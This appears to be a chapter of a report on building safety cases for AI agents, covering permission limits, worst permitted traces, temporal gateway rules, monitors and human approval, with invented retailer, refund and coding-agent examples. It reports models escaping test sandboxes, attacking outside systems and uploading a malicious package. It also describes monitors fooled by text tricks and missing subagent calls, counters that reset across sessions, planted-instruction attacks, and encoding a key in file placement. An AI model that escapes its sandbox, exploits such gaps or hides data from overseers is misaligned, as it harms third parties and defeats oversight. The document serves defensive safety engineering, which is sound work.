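The leading AI companies combine permissions with monitoring for the agents they use internally, though not for every agent. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) collects what these companies have disclosed. Anthropic reports using website allowlists and running some, but not all, of its internal agents in sandboxes, which are isolated environments. OpenAI requires isolation for any workload that runs code written by a model. Google describes policy engines that check each proposed action against preset rules, then allow it, block it or ask the user.

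Monitoring covers much of this activity but has had serious gaps. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its internal agent traffic went unmonitored. But the monitors that read models' written reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests from which its models escaped in July 2026. Those models then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The sandbox and the monitoring therefore failed in the same incident. The 0.1% figure did not reveal this gap, because average coverage across all traffic is a poor measure of coverage for the riskiest part. By nuclear standards, the tests should not have run without a working monitor. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to tests and training in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

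In March 2026, METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, had found similar gaps at Anthropic, where one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of the company's monitoring of its agents. The monitoring did not catch calls from subagents (agents started by another agent), and simple tricks in the text reliably fooled the monitors even when their instructions warned of the attack. Such testing is the AI counterpart of surveillance at a nuclear plant, where someone has to test that the protective equipment works.

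Charnock and colleagues want such assessments to run continuously and to cover permissions and sandboxes as well as monitors, with public reports at least quarterly. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. The assessments published so far have been short and narrow, and no company has had its permissions assessed in this way except in an incident investigation.

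### Many agent harms have no measurable threshold

Intrinsic safety works because engineers can measure how much energy ignites a gas. In the test apparatus described in the Bureau of Indian Standards document, four tungsten wires sweep across a rotating cadmium disc in a small chamber filled with an explosive mixture, repeatedly making and breaking the circuit being tested. The circuit passes if the mixture doesn't ignite within a set number of turns.

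Nobody can build a comparable apparatus for testing emails. A tester could send a thousand harmless messages to customers and learn little about the next one, which might promise free lifetime repairs. Attackers who plant instructions for an agent also look for its weakest point, unlike hydrogen around a circuit, so a measured threshold for harmful text would become less reliable once attackers learned it.

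Run-time assurance has the same difficulty, because its monitor must measure how far the system is from danger. The monitor can calculate that margin in meters from the drone's distance and braking power, or in dollars from the refund agent's total. It can't calculate how many more sentences an agent may write before one of them misleads the police. Mirto and colleagues make the related point that nobody can state goals such as "escalate appropriately" as a simple property of inputs and outputs, because they depend on context and on what happens over time.

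The comparison therefore works best for agents whose worst harm can be counted, such as money in an account, bookings in a hotel or records in a table. Even then, people have to choose the threshold, because a retailer can't determine by experiment whether $20,000 is too much to lose.

### Software limits can be exact

A defender of static limits can argue that the gateway's refund limit is more exact than physical limits, which are approximate. The energy limits for electronic current limiters make ignition "sufficiently unlikely" rather than impossible, and a circuit that passes by the standard's tables might still ignite the gas in the test apparatus, because the apparatus varies in sensitivity. Engineers add safety factors to allow for this. The gateway's refund rule needs no safety factor because it allows $499 and refuses $500 every time.

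A reactor's protection system must act early because pressure keeps rising while it responds, and a drone needs time to stop. The retailer's gateway has no such delay because it blocks a payment before any money moves. If these delays are why other industries add controls during operation, the retailer may not need those controls.

This is a good argument against copying every requirement from a nuclear plant. A refund account with $20,000 and no overdraft stops paying out at exactly $20,000, so the retailer doesn't need a warning at $19,000 to prevent a larger loss. The argument is weaker where the gateway depends on reports that arrive late, as it did when three transfers were in progress at once. It also doesn't remove the need for surveillance, because an exact rule enforces nothing if somebody leaves the gateway in log-only mode.

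An exact limit helps only if it restricts the quantity that causes the harm. Limits on electrical energy and dollars do this, because electrical energy ignites the gas and the retailer's losses are in dollars. An exact list of permitted email recipients doesn't prevent an agent from sending them false information. Stockbrokers' limits are also exact numbers in software, but the SEC's Market Access Rule still requires reports after each trade.

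## Choose and test runtime controls

When the worst permitted trace does more harm than the retailer will tolerate, a tighter static limit is usually the easiest remedy. If no such limit would reduce the harm enough without stopping the agent from doing its job, the safety case needs a runtime control. The right control depends on how the harm can occur within the static limits.

### Match each gap to a control

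| Gap | Control | What the control needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many acceptable actions | A total or a rate limit | A shared record of earlier actions | Any harm below the cap |
| An acceptable action at the wrong time | A rule on ordering, freshness or expiry | A clock, and usually a record of earlier events | A bad action in the right order |
| Acceptable actions that combine badly | Data tracking | Labels that follow data through every tool | Secrets that show only across runs |
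| Text or code that no rule can judge | A classifier or a human checkpoint | Measured error rates | Whatever the reviewer misses |
| Anything the other controls miss | Revocation and rollback | Quick detection and an effect that staff can undo | Effects that nobody can undo |

A control usually closes only the gap in its own row. The retailer's $20,000 daily total doesn't prevent the agent from revealing suppliers' prices, because a single email can do that. Evidence that a control works is also harder to collect further down the table. A reviewer can work out what a total allows by reading the rule, but only an experiment can show how often a person approves a bad request. The retailer should therefore use the controls in the lower rows only for harm that those in the upper rows can't prevent.

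Human checkpoints suit actions that are rare, large or hard to undo. They also suit requirements that don't describe any particular tool call. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives the example that agents should act in the customer's best financial interest. This rule doesn't specify an action, field or user, so a gateway can't apply it.

Revocation withdraws a permission while the agent is running. It stops later requests but not payments already in progress. It can also be slow to take effect. If the agent holds an access token that lasts an hour, and the payment system doesn't check for cancelled tokens, the agent can keep issuing refunds until the token expires. Testers should measure the time from the revocation order to the last successful call, because it is part of the delay in the formula for the loss before a stop.

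Rollback works only within an undo period, which has to be longer than the time it takes to notice the problem. If the retailer pays the day's refunds in one batch at midnight, staff who find a fault at 4 p.m. can cancel them all at no cost. A 30-day trash folder is enough for a deletion that somebody notices within a week, but some problems go unnoticed for longer. Anthropic took 72 days to find its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police. An email can't be undone once the customer has read it.

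### Dogwood's rules about past events

AWS released Dogwood, its language for rules about an agent's earlier actions, in August 2026. Brooker, who had published *Agent Safety is a Box* that January, co-wrote the release with two others. In a post on how to use the language, AWS calls stateless controls "necessary but often insufficient" for agents. Its examples include an agent that looks up a customer, hallucinates a different account number and transfers money to that account, and an agent that approves and denies the same insurance claim within seconds. A stateless rule would allow all of these calls.

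The gateway keeps a record of events for Dogwood to use. According to AWS, a tool call produces up to three kinds of event: a "request" with the call's arguments, a "response" with the results if the tool succeeds, and an "error" if the gateway refuses the call or the tool fails. A rule can then test the record in four ways:

- **Formerly:** whether a matching event occurred within a time window. The retailer could require that the agent looked up the order in the last five minutes.
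- **Since:** whether something has stayed true since an earlier event. A refund for a lost parcel could require a recent report of the loss and no report of delivery after it.
- **Count:** how many matching events occurred in the window, as in "no more than three refunds an hour".
- **Sum:** what a field of those events adds up to, as in a cap on total refunds.

According to InfoQ, the Dogwood language sits on top of Cedar. Before each decision, Dogwood's interpreter evaluates the condition using the event record and passes the result to Cedar as one more fact about the request. Cedar then makes its usual stateless decision.

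A rule can also require fields in the current request to match fields in the earlier event. In one of AWS's examples, a bank's agent needs a supervisor's approval for any refund above $500, and the approval must have the same charge number as the refund. Without that match, approval for one charge would allow a refund on another.

Whoever writes a rule has to choose whether it checks requests or responses. A cap should add up requests, because transfers still in progress have no response yet. AWS's sample cool-down, which forbids a transfer within one minute of the last completed one, checks responses instead. If it checked requests, every transfer would match its own request, and the gateway would block them all. Some conditions are also weaker than they look. AWS warns that its sample rule for requiring two approvals counts events, not people, so one person could satisfy it by approving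 twice.

Some rules in a Dogwood file may not be exact, because rules can call a classifier, for instance to refuse a complaint that appears to contain a Social Security number. Rules that do this need measured error rates, as any classifier does.

### What the event record costs

The largest drawback is the loss of formal analysis. InfoQ reports that Cedar's analysis tools don't support temporal conditions, Dogwood's term for conditions on past events. AWS gave this as its reason for building a separate language.

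The retailer can keep part of the proof by writing every rule about past events as a "forbid". A forbid can only remove permissions, so the gateway still denies everything the plain Cedar rules would deny. If a solver has proved that the Cedar rules exclude refunds of $500 or more, that proof still holds after the retailer adds the forbids. The proof doesn't cover whether the forbids themselves work, so the retailer needs to test them.

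A second limitation is that AWS lets a condition look back at most 24 hours, so Dogwood can't enforce a weekly total on its gateway. The window slides with the clock instead of resetting at midnight. This is stricter than a calendar-day limit, under which an agent could spend one day's total at 11:59 p.m. and the next day's two minutes later. Short windows can still allow a large daily total because the agent can spend up to the limit again and again. For example, an AWS sample cap keeps transfers below $3,000 in any five minutes, but a day has 288 such periods, so the agent could still transfer about $864,000.

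The most serious limitation for a safety case is that the record covers a single session. If each session has a cap *C* and the agent can use *k* sessions, then

**the most it can spend is k × C.**

A $20,000 cap per session allows up to $4 million a day if a retailer opens a new session for each of its 200 daily customer conversations. The software that calls the gateway chooses the session number, so AWS says a session-based rate limit is "not a security control against a determined caller". If trusted software outside the agent chooses the number, the agent can't reset the count deliberately, but the count still restarts with each new session.

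AWS recommends keeping sessions as narrow as possible because the gateway authorizes only one request at a time in each session. Narrower sessions improve speed but make totals harder to limit, because activity is spread across more sessions. AWS says that rewording the rule cannot enforce a total across sessions. The retailer would have to keep that total elsewhere, such as in the payment system or the account with no overdraft.

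Changing the rules can also reset the count. When someone adds or changes a temporal rule, AWS ends all active sessions governed by that set of rules, and each replacement session starts with an empty history. If the agent has issued $19,000 in refunds by noon and an administrator then corrects an unrelated temporal rule in that set, the agent could issue another $20,000 that afternoon, for a total of $39,000.

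The rules also don't control requests between AWS's gateway and an agent or tool hosted on AWS's runtime in a different account or region. If a request passes through the company's own infrastructure on the way, that infrastructure must forward a token that links the steps. The event record also needs protection, because it contains the arguments of past tool calls, which may include customers' data.

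### A trading cap that leaves out the trades

AWS's post about the private bank shows why a cap on financial exposure needs testing. The cap is $60,000 of trades per session. In the post's table of expected results, the gateway allows trades of $15,000 and $22,000, then refuses one of $30,000 because the total would reach $67,000.

The rule printed in a republished copy of the post wouldn't produce those results, because it adds up a "cost" field from price lookups instead of trades. The copy garbles some of the post's commands, so the error may not be in AWS's original.

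Automatic validation might not catch the mistake. AWS's compiler checks that every name in a rule exists in the tool descriptions, so it would reject the rule if the price tool had no "cost" argument. If the tool did have one, the incorrect rule would pass this check.

An AWS documentation page gives another rule with a $60,000 limit, and this one adds up the right events. It totals the amounts in transfer requests over 24 hours, including the current request. But it is a "permit" rule, so it can't stop a transfer that another permit rule allows. The same page has a sample rule that permits transfers to any account the agent has recently looked up. If a company used both rules in one gateway, a transfer over the cap could pass under the second.

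The bank's rules have this problem throughout. As printed in the copy, five of them permit trades under different conditions, so a trade needs to satisfy only one of the five. A trade with a fresh market price would pass without the adviser's approval and regardless of the total. The rule meant to stop trading after 15 minutes without the adviser is also backwards, because it permits trades when the adviser has not interacted with the agent in the last 15 minutes.

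The sample rule in AWS's later post on writing rules from plain English avoids these faults. It blocks a transfer if the total over the past 12 hours would exceed $50,000. It adds up the transfer requests themselves, and it is a forbid rule, so no permit can override it. AWS now says that, by convention, permits grant a capability and forbids limit it. The rule still has the session problem, and its 12-hour window allows about $100,000 a day.

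### Test the cap with requests it should refuse

A tester can find most of these faults without reading the rule. Suppose the retailer writes a forbid rule to block any refund that would take the 24-hour total above $20,000. Before each test, the tester starts from a clean record and issues 40 refunds of $499, which total $19,960.

| Next step | Correct result | What a different result suggests |
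|---|---|---|
| Request $50 | Refuse | The sum leaves out refunds or uses the wrong units |
| Request $40 | Allow, since the total is exactly $20,000 | The rule uses "at least" where it should use "more than" |
| Open a new session and request $50 | Refuse | The count restarts with each session |
| Change another temporal rule and request $50 | Refuse | Rule changes erase the count |
| Disconnect the event record and request $20 | Refuse | The gateway allows calls it can't check |

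AWS's gateway will probably fail the third and fourth tests, because AWS documents both kinds of reset. The safety case would need another control to close this known gap. Units need a separate check because a tool may count in cents, in which case a limit of 20,000 meant as dollars would stop the agent at $200. A limit set in cents on a tool that counts in dollars would be a hundred times too high.

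AWS's documentation and its post on writing rules conflict on whether refused requests count toward a limit on requests. The documentation defines a request event as a record of an *authorized* request and puts refused calls under "error", while the post says that refused attempts also count. To find out which is true, the tester could request $50, receive the refusal, and then request $30. If refused requests don't count, the total is $19,990 and the gateway should allow the second refund; if they do, the total is $20,040 and the gateway should refuse it. Counting refused requests doesn't let more money out, but a faulty agent that keeps retrying could block legitimate refunds for a day.

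Companies can also replay old traffic to test new rules. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a service AWS has released in preview. A language model drafts rules from a company's documents, and automated reasoning flags rules that conflict. Before accepting a change, staff can see which recorded calls it would block. This is a good way to find harmless work that a new rule would stop, but it is less useful for finding harm that the rule would miss, because a company's recorded calls may not include an incident like the $67,000 trading spree. Pogorelec doesn't mention whether the reasoning covers temporal conditions.

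### How well people judge the next action

AWS's rules can hold an action until a person approves it, but that person may still miss a problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people approve harmful requests that look harmless. In its main example, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks for approval to send that file to the auditor. The tool and recipient are permitted, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

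The researchers recruited 80 volunteers and gave each of them one of four approval screens. Every participant made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's restriction, for 960 decisions in total.

| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds |
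| Prompt with the call's exact arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
| Original restriction and a full log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts with a summary of consequences | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds |

The summary combined the relevant steps in one statement, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and the attachment was in a pending email to the auditor. It didn't include a judgment on whether this broke the restriction.

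Most of the improvement came from showing people the facts. The further gain from the summary is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, the estimated reduction in unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on several steps in sequence, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

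A safety case can use this study to argue against relying on an ordinary prompt. It shouldn't use 24.2% as the error rate of the retailer's own staff, because the participants were unpaid volunteers from social media and the analysis was exploratory. Half of the requests they reviewed were violations, whereas an employee might see one bad request in a thousand and get into the habit of approving. Even at the study's best rate, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, so this kind of checkpoint doesn't set an upper limit on harm.

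### Put a monitor's results in the safety case

Hossain and colleagues also tested the monitor that would supply such summaries. It records the agent's tool calls and ignores the agent's account of them. When the agent writes a file, the monitor links the file to everything that went into it. Before a consequential action, the monitor compares the action's combined effect with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". When used as a gate, it blocks any action that returns "violation" or "unknown".

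An entry for this monitor in a safety case might look like this:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Detection | 107 of 120 violations (89.2%) |
| Source of the test cases | 24 attack templates with five scripted variants each |
| False alarms | 5 of 120 harmless actions, and 2 more marked unknown |
| Delay | A median of 24 milliseconds, before the action takes effect |
| Effect as a gate | Unsafe effects in 6 of 120 attacked runs (5.0%), down from 52 (43.3%), for one agent |
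| Cost to useful work | 100 of 120 harmless runs completed, down from 104, for the same agent |
| Shared parts | The gate and the reviewer's screen use the same record |
| Incomplete data | Detection of multi-step violations falls from 69 of 80 to 51 of 80 |

Much of the detection depends on tracking the data. Without the links between files, the monitor caught 48 of the 80 multi-step violations, and without any record of earlier events it caught 16. The gate worked similarly with a second agent, reducing the number of runs with unsafe effects from 58 to 7. Both agents used small models that were well behind the leading ones, so their rate of unsafe attempts is weak evidence of how often a current agent would make them. The detection results apply better to current agents because the monitor doesn't use a language model.

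If the 120 violations were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would run from about 82% to 94%. But they came from only 24 templates, and if all five variants of a template always succeeded or failed together, the interval would widen to about 71% to 97%. A safety case should use the lower end. To support a stronger claim, such as a miss rate below 1%, a monitor would need to catch all of about 300 independent violations.

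**False alarms.** In the study, 107 of the monitor's 112 alerts were correct, but half of the test cases were violations. If only one call in 1,000 were a violation in the retailer's ordinary work, the monitor would raise about 47 false alerts for every true one at the study's rates. With 1,000 calls a day, it would hold about 58 harmless calls, including some it marked as unknown. Participants took 33 seconds per call, so a person would need about half an hour a day to review them. That workload is manageable, but a reviewer who approves so many harmless calls may stop reading them closely.

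This monitor checks an action before it takes effect, so a violation it catches does no harm. For a monitor that reads logs afterwards, the delay between a violation and the response should be measured in a drill that includes the people who respond.

Suppose the gate blocks every violation it detects and every unknown, and a person reviews whatever it lets through. The monitor wrongly allowed 7 of the 120 violations, or 5.8%, and the safety case should use that figure until reviewers have been tested with wrong summaries. It shouldn't multiply 5.8% by the 24.2% of unsafe requests that people approved with the summary, which would give 1.4%, because those participants saw correct summaries. A monitor that misses a violation would also write the summary for it, so the reviewer would read a reassuring account of a bad action. If reviewers did no better than with an ordinary prompt, 3.2% of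 violations would get through, and if they trusted the summary completely, all 5.8% would. Hossain and colleagues propose a study in which reviewers see deliberately wrong summaries.

Any two controls may depend on the same log, network, supplier or model, and a fault there can disable both. An author who multiplies their miss rates needs evidence that the misses are independent.

If the gateway allows calls while the monitor is unavailable, unsafe effects return to their unmonitored rate. At the rates in the study, a monitor that is down 1% of the time would raise the average rate of unsafe effects only from 5.0% to 5.4%, but the rate during the outage would be 43.3%, and an attack may well come then. The gateway should therefore refuse consequential calls when the monitor doesn't respond, and someone should confirm that it does by switching the monitor off.

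AWS's product shows why a test is necessary. When a temporal rule is in place, the gateway rejects any request without a session number. If the gateway's own account lacks a certain permission, AWS says only that temporal enforcement "fails", which could mean the gateway refuses every call or stops applying the rules. AWS can log whether temporal evaluation ran for each request, so the retailer could raise an alarm if a refund goes through without it.

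Refusing calls can also stop harmless work. When the invoice monitor received incomplete data and blocked every unknown, the agent completed only 76.7% of its harmless runs. Staff under pressure to finish the work may then switch the monitor to log-only mode. The retailer can prepare by agreeing on a tighter static limit for outages, such as refunds of at most $20 from an account that holds $1,000. The agent can then do some of its work without the monitor and lose at most $1,000.

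## Three agents judged by the worst permitted trace

The three agents in this section and the figures for their workloads and losses are invented. Each verdict compares the harm from the agent's worst permitted trace with the loss its owner will tolerate.

### An agent that sorts copied files

The retailer wants to sort 1,000 old documents into folders named "keep", "archive" and "discard". An employee copies them to a spare machine that has no network connection and runs the model locally. The agent may read any copy and move it to one of the three folders. The machine shuts down after eight hours. The employee then takes away a list of which file went where and wipes the machine.

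In the worst permitted trace, the agent puts every file in the wrong folder and keeps shuffling files until the machine shuts down. Someone then has to sort the documents by hand. At 15 seconds a file and $30 an hour, that takes 4 hours and 10 minutes and costs $125. Eight hours of machine time at $2 an hour adds $16:

**$125 + $16 = $141.**

The retailer would tolerate a loss of $500, so static limits are a complete safety case for this agent. An attacker's instruction hidden in one of the documents doesn't change the result, because the calculation already assumes the agent sorts as badly as it can.

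Isolation matters more here than the list of actions. With a command line, the agent could also delete every copy, but the loss would still be $141. According to *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, has a "full-auto" mode because its sandbox limits the damage.

The verdict reverses if the machine can send data out. For example, a document viewer might load an image from a web address written in a document, and that address can carry data. If the files hold 1,000 customers' bank details and each exposed customer costs the retailer $150, the worst trace costs $150,000. The employee should therefore try to reach an outside address from the machine before each batch. Anthropic wrongly believed its test machines were offline, and its partners must now keep cybersecurity tests offline by default, according to eSecurity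 Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. A review of the company's internal evaluations also found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had exploited, though none led to a break-in elsewhere.

The verdict also reverses if anyone relies on the sorting without checking it. Suppose the employee deletes the originals of everything in "discard" without looking. In the worst trace, the employee then deletes all 1,000 originals, which would cost $200,000 to replace at $200 each. Checking 50 random files would miss a single misfiled contract 95% of the time, so someone has to look at every file in that folder before deleting its original.

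The list of files must also be visible only to people who may read the documents. Placing a file in one of three folders can encode log₂(3), or about 1.58 bits, so the placement of 162 files can encode a 256-bit encryption key.

### The refund agent, judged on two harms

The refund agent may look up an order, issue a refund below $500, and send one of several fixed replies, including a refusal. Suppose 200 customers a day are owed refunds averaging $80, or $16,000 in all. Each day, the retailer will tolerate $20,000 in wrongful refunds and two wrongly refused customers.

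Static limits fail on the first harm because the agent can repeat a permitted refund until it has paid out nearly $1.8 million in an hour. The agent passes if refunds are also capped at $20,000 a day across all sessions. This cap depends on the history of earlier refunds, but the bound still doesn't depend on the model.

The same total does nothing for customers who are owed money:

| | The retailer's money | Customers owed a refund |
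|---|---|---|
| Claim | Wrongful refunds cost at most $20,000 a day | The agent wrongly refuses at most 2 customers a day |
| Worst trace with only the $500 limit | About $1.8 million in an hour | All 200 refused |
| Worst trace with the daily total | $20,000 | All 200 refused |
| Verdict with the daily total | Complete | Incomplete |
| What would reverse it | An automatic top-up of the refund account, or a count that restarts with each session | A route to a refund that doesn't depend on the agent |

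In the worst trace for customers, the agent pays no refunds, so the retailer's accounts show no problem. The daily limit on total refunds can also make things worse for customers. If the agent pays $19,960 to 40 people who are owed nothing, the remaining $40 won't cover an average refund, and everyone else has to wait.

No refusal rule can fix this, because a gateway can stop a refund but can't make the agent issue one. Computer scientists call a requirement that something good eventually happens a liveness property. Brooker uses "liveness" for an agent's success rate and cost. His box protects the retailer's money, but whether customers get what they are owed depends on how well the agent works.

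The retailer could make it possible for a safety case to cover that harm by recording claims outside the agent. Customers would file claims on a web form, and the order system would send any claim still unpaid after 24 hours to an employee. If the agent refused or ignored all 200 customers, the employee could review their claims in 6 hours and 40 minutes, at two minutes per claim. The harm in the worst trace would then be a day's delay plus any mistakes the employee made. This is a runtime control, so the safety case needs evidence that the order system forwards the claims and that the employee has time to review them.

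### A coding agent with open internet access

A software company has 5,000 business customers, and their copies of its product update every night from the main branch of its repository. The company's coding agent may change any file in the repository, including on the main branch. It may also run commands and contact any internet address. The company would tolerate a loss of $1 million.

In one permitted trace, the agent hides a back door in the product, and the nightly update installs it at every customer. If each spends $20,000 on the clean-up, the loss is

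**5,000 × $20,000 = $100 million.**

Even this isn't an upper bound, because the agent can also attack organizations unrelated to the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* recounts that during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Those models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards in Anthropic's released products, but a worst-trace calculation leaves out safeguards inside the model anyway.

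The company could try several static limits:

| Static limit | Tasks the agent loses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No changes to the main branch | Fixes that go live without a person | A reviewer merges harmful code; the agent attacks outsiders |
| Internet access to 50 approved sites only | Work with unfamiliar libraries | The agent leaks data through an approved site or writes harmful code |
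| No internet access | Installing new packages, testing against live services | The agent writes harmful code |
| No changes to the repository | Nearly all of its job | The agent gives bad advice |

Some of these limits are worth having. Kanchi describes an agent in the Cline coding project whose only task was to sort incoming issues, but it shared credentials with the release system. An attacker who compromised the agent published an unauthorized version of a tool with millions of users. Separate credentials would have blocked that route and still let the agent do all its work.

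But no limit in the table both keeps the agent useful and brings the damage from the worst trace below $1 million. Static limits are therefore not a complete safety case, and the company also needs runtime controls and evidence about the model. Static limits would be enough if the agent wrote only throwaway prototypes on an isolated machine, because it would then be much like the file sorter.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) shows how much work the alternative takes. It drafts a safety case for a fictional company, RobotCorp, that wants a coding agent to write software for robots that work beside people. The main claim is that, over three months, the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm, defined as a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty.

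They concluded that nobody could make this case as first framed. To make it feasible, they widened the system to include the development process and the robots, and added controls to both. They also changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to fund more work on the controls.

Several of the draft's controls would suit the invented software company too:

- Two people review each safety-relevant change. Neither asked the agent for it, and they don't see the agent's explanation on the first pass.
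- Software looks for harmful behavior assembled from several changes that each look harmless.
- If anyone confirms sabotage, the company suspends the agent and withdraws its contributions from every build until it has checked them again.
- After any update to the model, its surrounding software or its permissions, the agent may only propose changes until new tests pass.

The evidence for these controls doesn't exist yet. The draft also proposes a static limit on the robot itself, a physical cap on its output that the agent's code can't override. If the cap were low enough that the robot couldn't hurt anyone, it could complete the case that the robot's movements won't cause injuries. The $10 million claim would remain unproven, because sabotaged code could still stop a customer's factory.

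### What shrinking permissions costs

Owners can sometimes make a static case complete by removing permissions until the worst permitted trace is tolerable. The file sorter loses little this way. If it can't look up unfamiliar suppliers online, it might leave 40 documents for a person to sort, which takes a minute each.

The refund agent's $20,000 daily limit is too low for the retailer's busiest days. If 325 customers are owed an average of $80 each on a day after Christmas, the refunds come to $26,000, and 75 of those customers must wait. The retailer can raise the limit to $30,000 for that week, but only if it will accept a possible loss of $30,000 a day.

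Owners can often remove more tools than they expect if they test what the agent needs. In *PRISM*, Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026) took tools away from agents in resettable test environments and recorded whether they could still finish their tasks. Cutting the average number of tools from 45.7 to 9.9 lowered the success rate only from 79.4% to 78.2%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Disabling tools because they looked risky left more tools, 17.4 on average, but lowered the success rate to 70.9%.

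An agent can use a tool often without needing it. One agent used a command line to search log files in 31% of its runs, but when the researchers removed the command line, the agent read copies of the same logs in cloud storage and finished the job.

The smaller tool sets also reduced the share of planted-instruction attacks that led to a high-risk action, from 58.2% to 6.1%. Most of the remaining cases were tasks that needed permission to change something. Removing unnecessary tools from the coding agent likewise leaves it with the permission that can do the most damage. The tests used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the success rates are out of date, but a newer model still needs permission to change a file when the task requires it.

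Making a permission depend on the task keeps more legitimate tasks working than removing it does. *SkillScope* (2026) studied "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do. After the researchers removed every action that exceeded the needs of some task, only 144 of 249 legitimate tasks still worked. When they instead added conditions that allowed each action only for tasks that called for it, all 249 worked. But agents still took an excessive action in 54 of the 472 cases where they had done so before, partly because they missed the condition among the other instructions. A worst-trace claim can therefore rely on such a condition only if a gateway enforces it, rather than leaving the agent to read and obey it.

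*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends judging permission limits by the attacks they prevent, the requests they wrongly deny, and the burden they place on users. That burden also affects safety because it can cause approval fatigue. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93% of the prompts from its coding agent.

Shrinking an agent's permissions is worthwhile when the lost tasks are worth less than the cost of the control that would otherwise be needed. Suppose the coding agent does 1,000 tasks a year, each worth $200, and 300 of them need the internet. Cutting off its internet access would lose the company $60,000 a year. If monitoring the agent's traffic would cost $150,000 a year, the company should cut the access, which is also safer because a monitor misses some attacks. If 900 tasks needed the internet, the company would lose $180,000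 a year, and paying for the monitor could make sense. The company has to pay for code review in either case.

### The case for trusting a track record

Employers don't apply this test to people. A bookkeeper may be able to transfer a company's entire balance, but the company relies on the bookkeeper's references and years of honest work. On this view, it is unreasonable to reject an agent because of a trace it has never come close to producing.

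The security writer Bruce Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, attacks this kind of reasoning in general. Writing mainly about terrorism, he makes four objections:

1. It counts only the costs of a decision and not the benefits.
2. It assumes that a proponent must prove the nightmare impossible.
3. It can support any position or its opposite, since not acting has a worst case too.
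4. It puts what people can imagine in place of what they know.

Failing the test means only that static limits are not enough and that the author needs other evidence. The agent does not have to be switched off, so the first and third objections are not decisive. Both still apply to how an owner sets the tolerable loss, which should account for the agent's value and how many mistakes the staff make without it.

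The second objection has less force here because the proponents themselves claim that the agent *cannot* go rogue, and that claim requires proof. Someone who claims only that it probably won't can use evidence about probabilities. The fourth objection is fair for the coding agent, whose $100 million loss depends on a guess about clean-up costs, but it doesn't apply to the refund agent, whose worst trace can be worked out from a written rule by multiplication.

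A clean record is also weaker evidence about an agent than about a person. The bookkeeper can lose a job or go to prison, while an agent has, as Parkinson and colleagues put it, "no fear of audit". A supplier can replace an agent's model overnight, and copies of one model share its faults in a way that different bookkeepers don't. Barrett and colleagues add that a model may recognize a test and behave differently in it.

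The amount of evidence needed depends on the failure rate an owner wants to rule out. If an agent fails independently in a fraction ε of its runs, the chance of *N* clean runs in a row is (1 − ε)^N. Setting this to 5% gives the number of clean runs that rules out a failure rate of ε or higher with 95% confidence:

**N = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − ε), rounded up.**

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed |
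|---|---|
| 25.9% | 10 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), a paper from a company that sells a gateway for agents, uses this formula to criticize products that stop asking for approval after ten clean runs. Ten clean runs are too few to rule out a failure rate of one in four. Even at a failure rate of 0.5%, an agent has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 unattended actions.

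The retailer can realistically use the refund agent's record to support the claim about customers. Two wrong refusals among 200 customers is 1%, so the retailer needs 299 correct decisions on randomly chosen refund requests from customers who are owed money. At 200 such requests a day, it could collect the sample within two days, but it should spread the sample over several weeks to include unusual complaints.

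An operating record alone can't support RobotCorp's claim, because each trial is a three-month period and 29,956 of them would take one agent 7,489 years. Running many copies at once would be quicker, but failures caused by their shared model wouldn't be independent.

Beyond the number of runs, an owner should check four things before trusting an agent on its record:

- **The runs had no safety net.** If a person approved each action, a clean record may show that the reviewer caught the mistakes. The retailer can let the agent decide on copies of real claims and grade every decision afterwards.
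- **The count includes the failures.** In the product that the paper describes, a rejected action resets the count to zero. But an agent that fails 5% of the time will still produce 59 clean runs in a row after 392 approvals on average, so a recent streak proves little if nobody counts the failures before it.
- **The conditions match.** The record belongs to one model version with one set of permissions. It should include attacks, because an agent that has met only honest customers has no record against dishonest ones.
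- **The owner can survive a failure.** The paper sets no number of clean runs for actions such as deleting a repository, because a clean record doesn't make them reversible.

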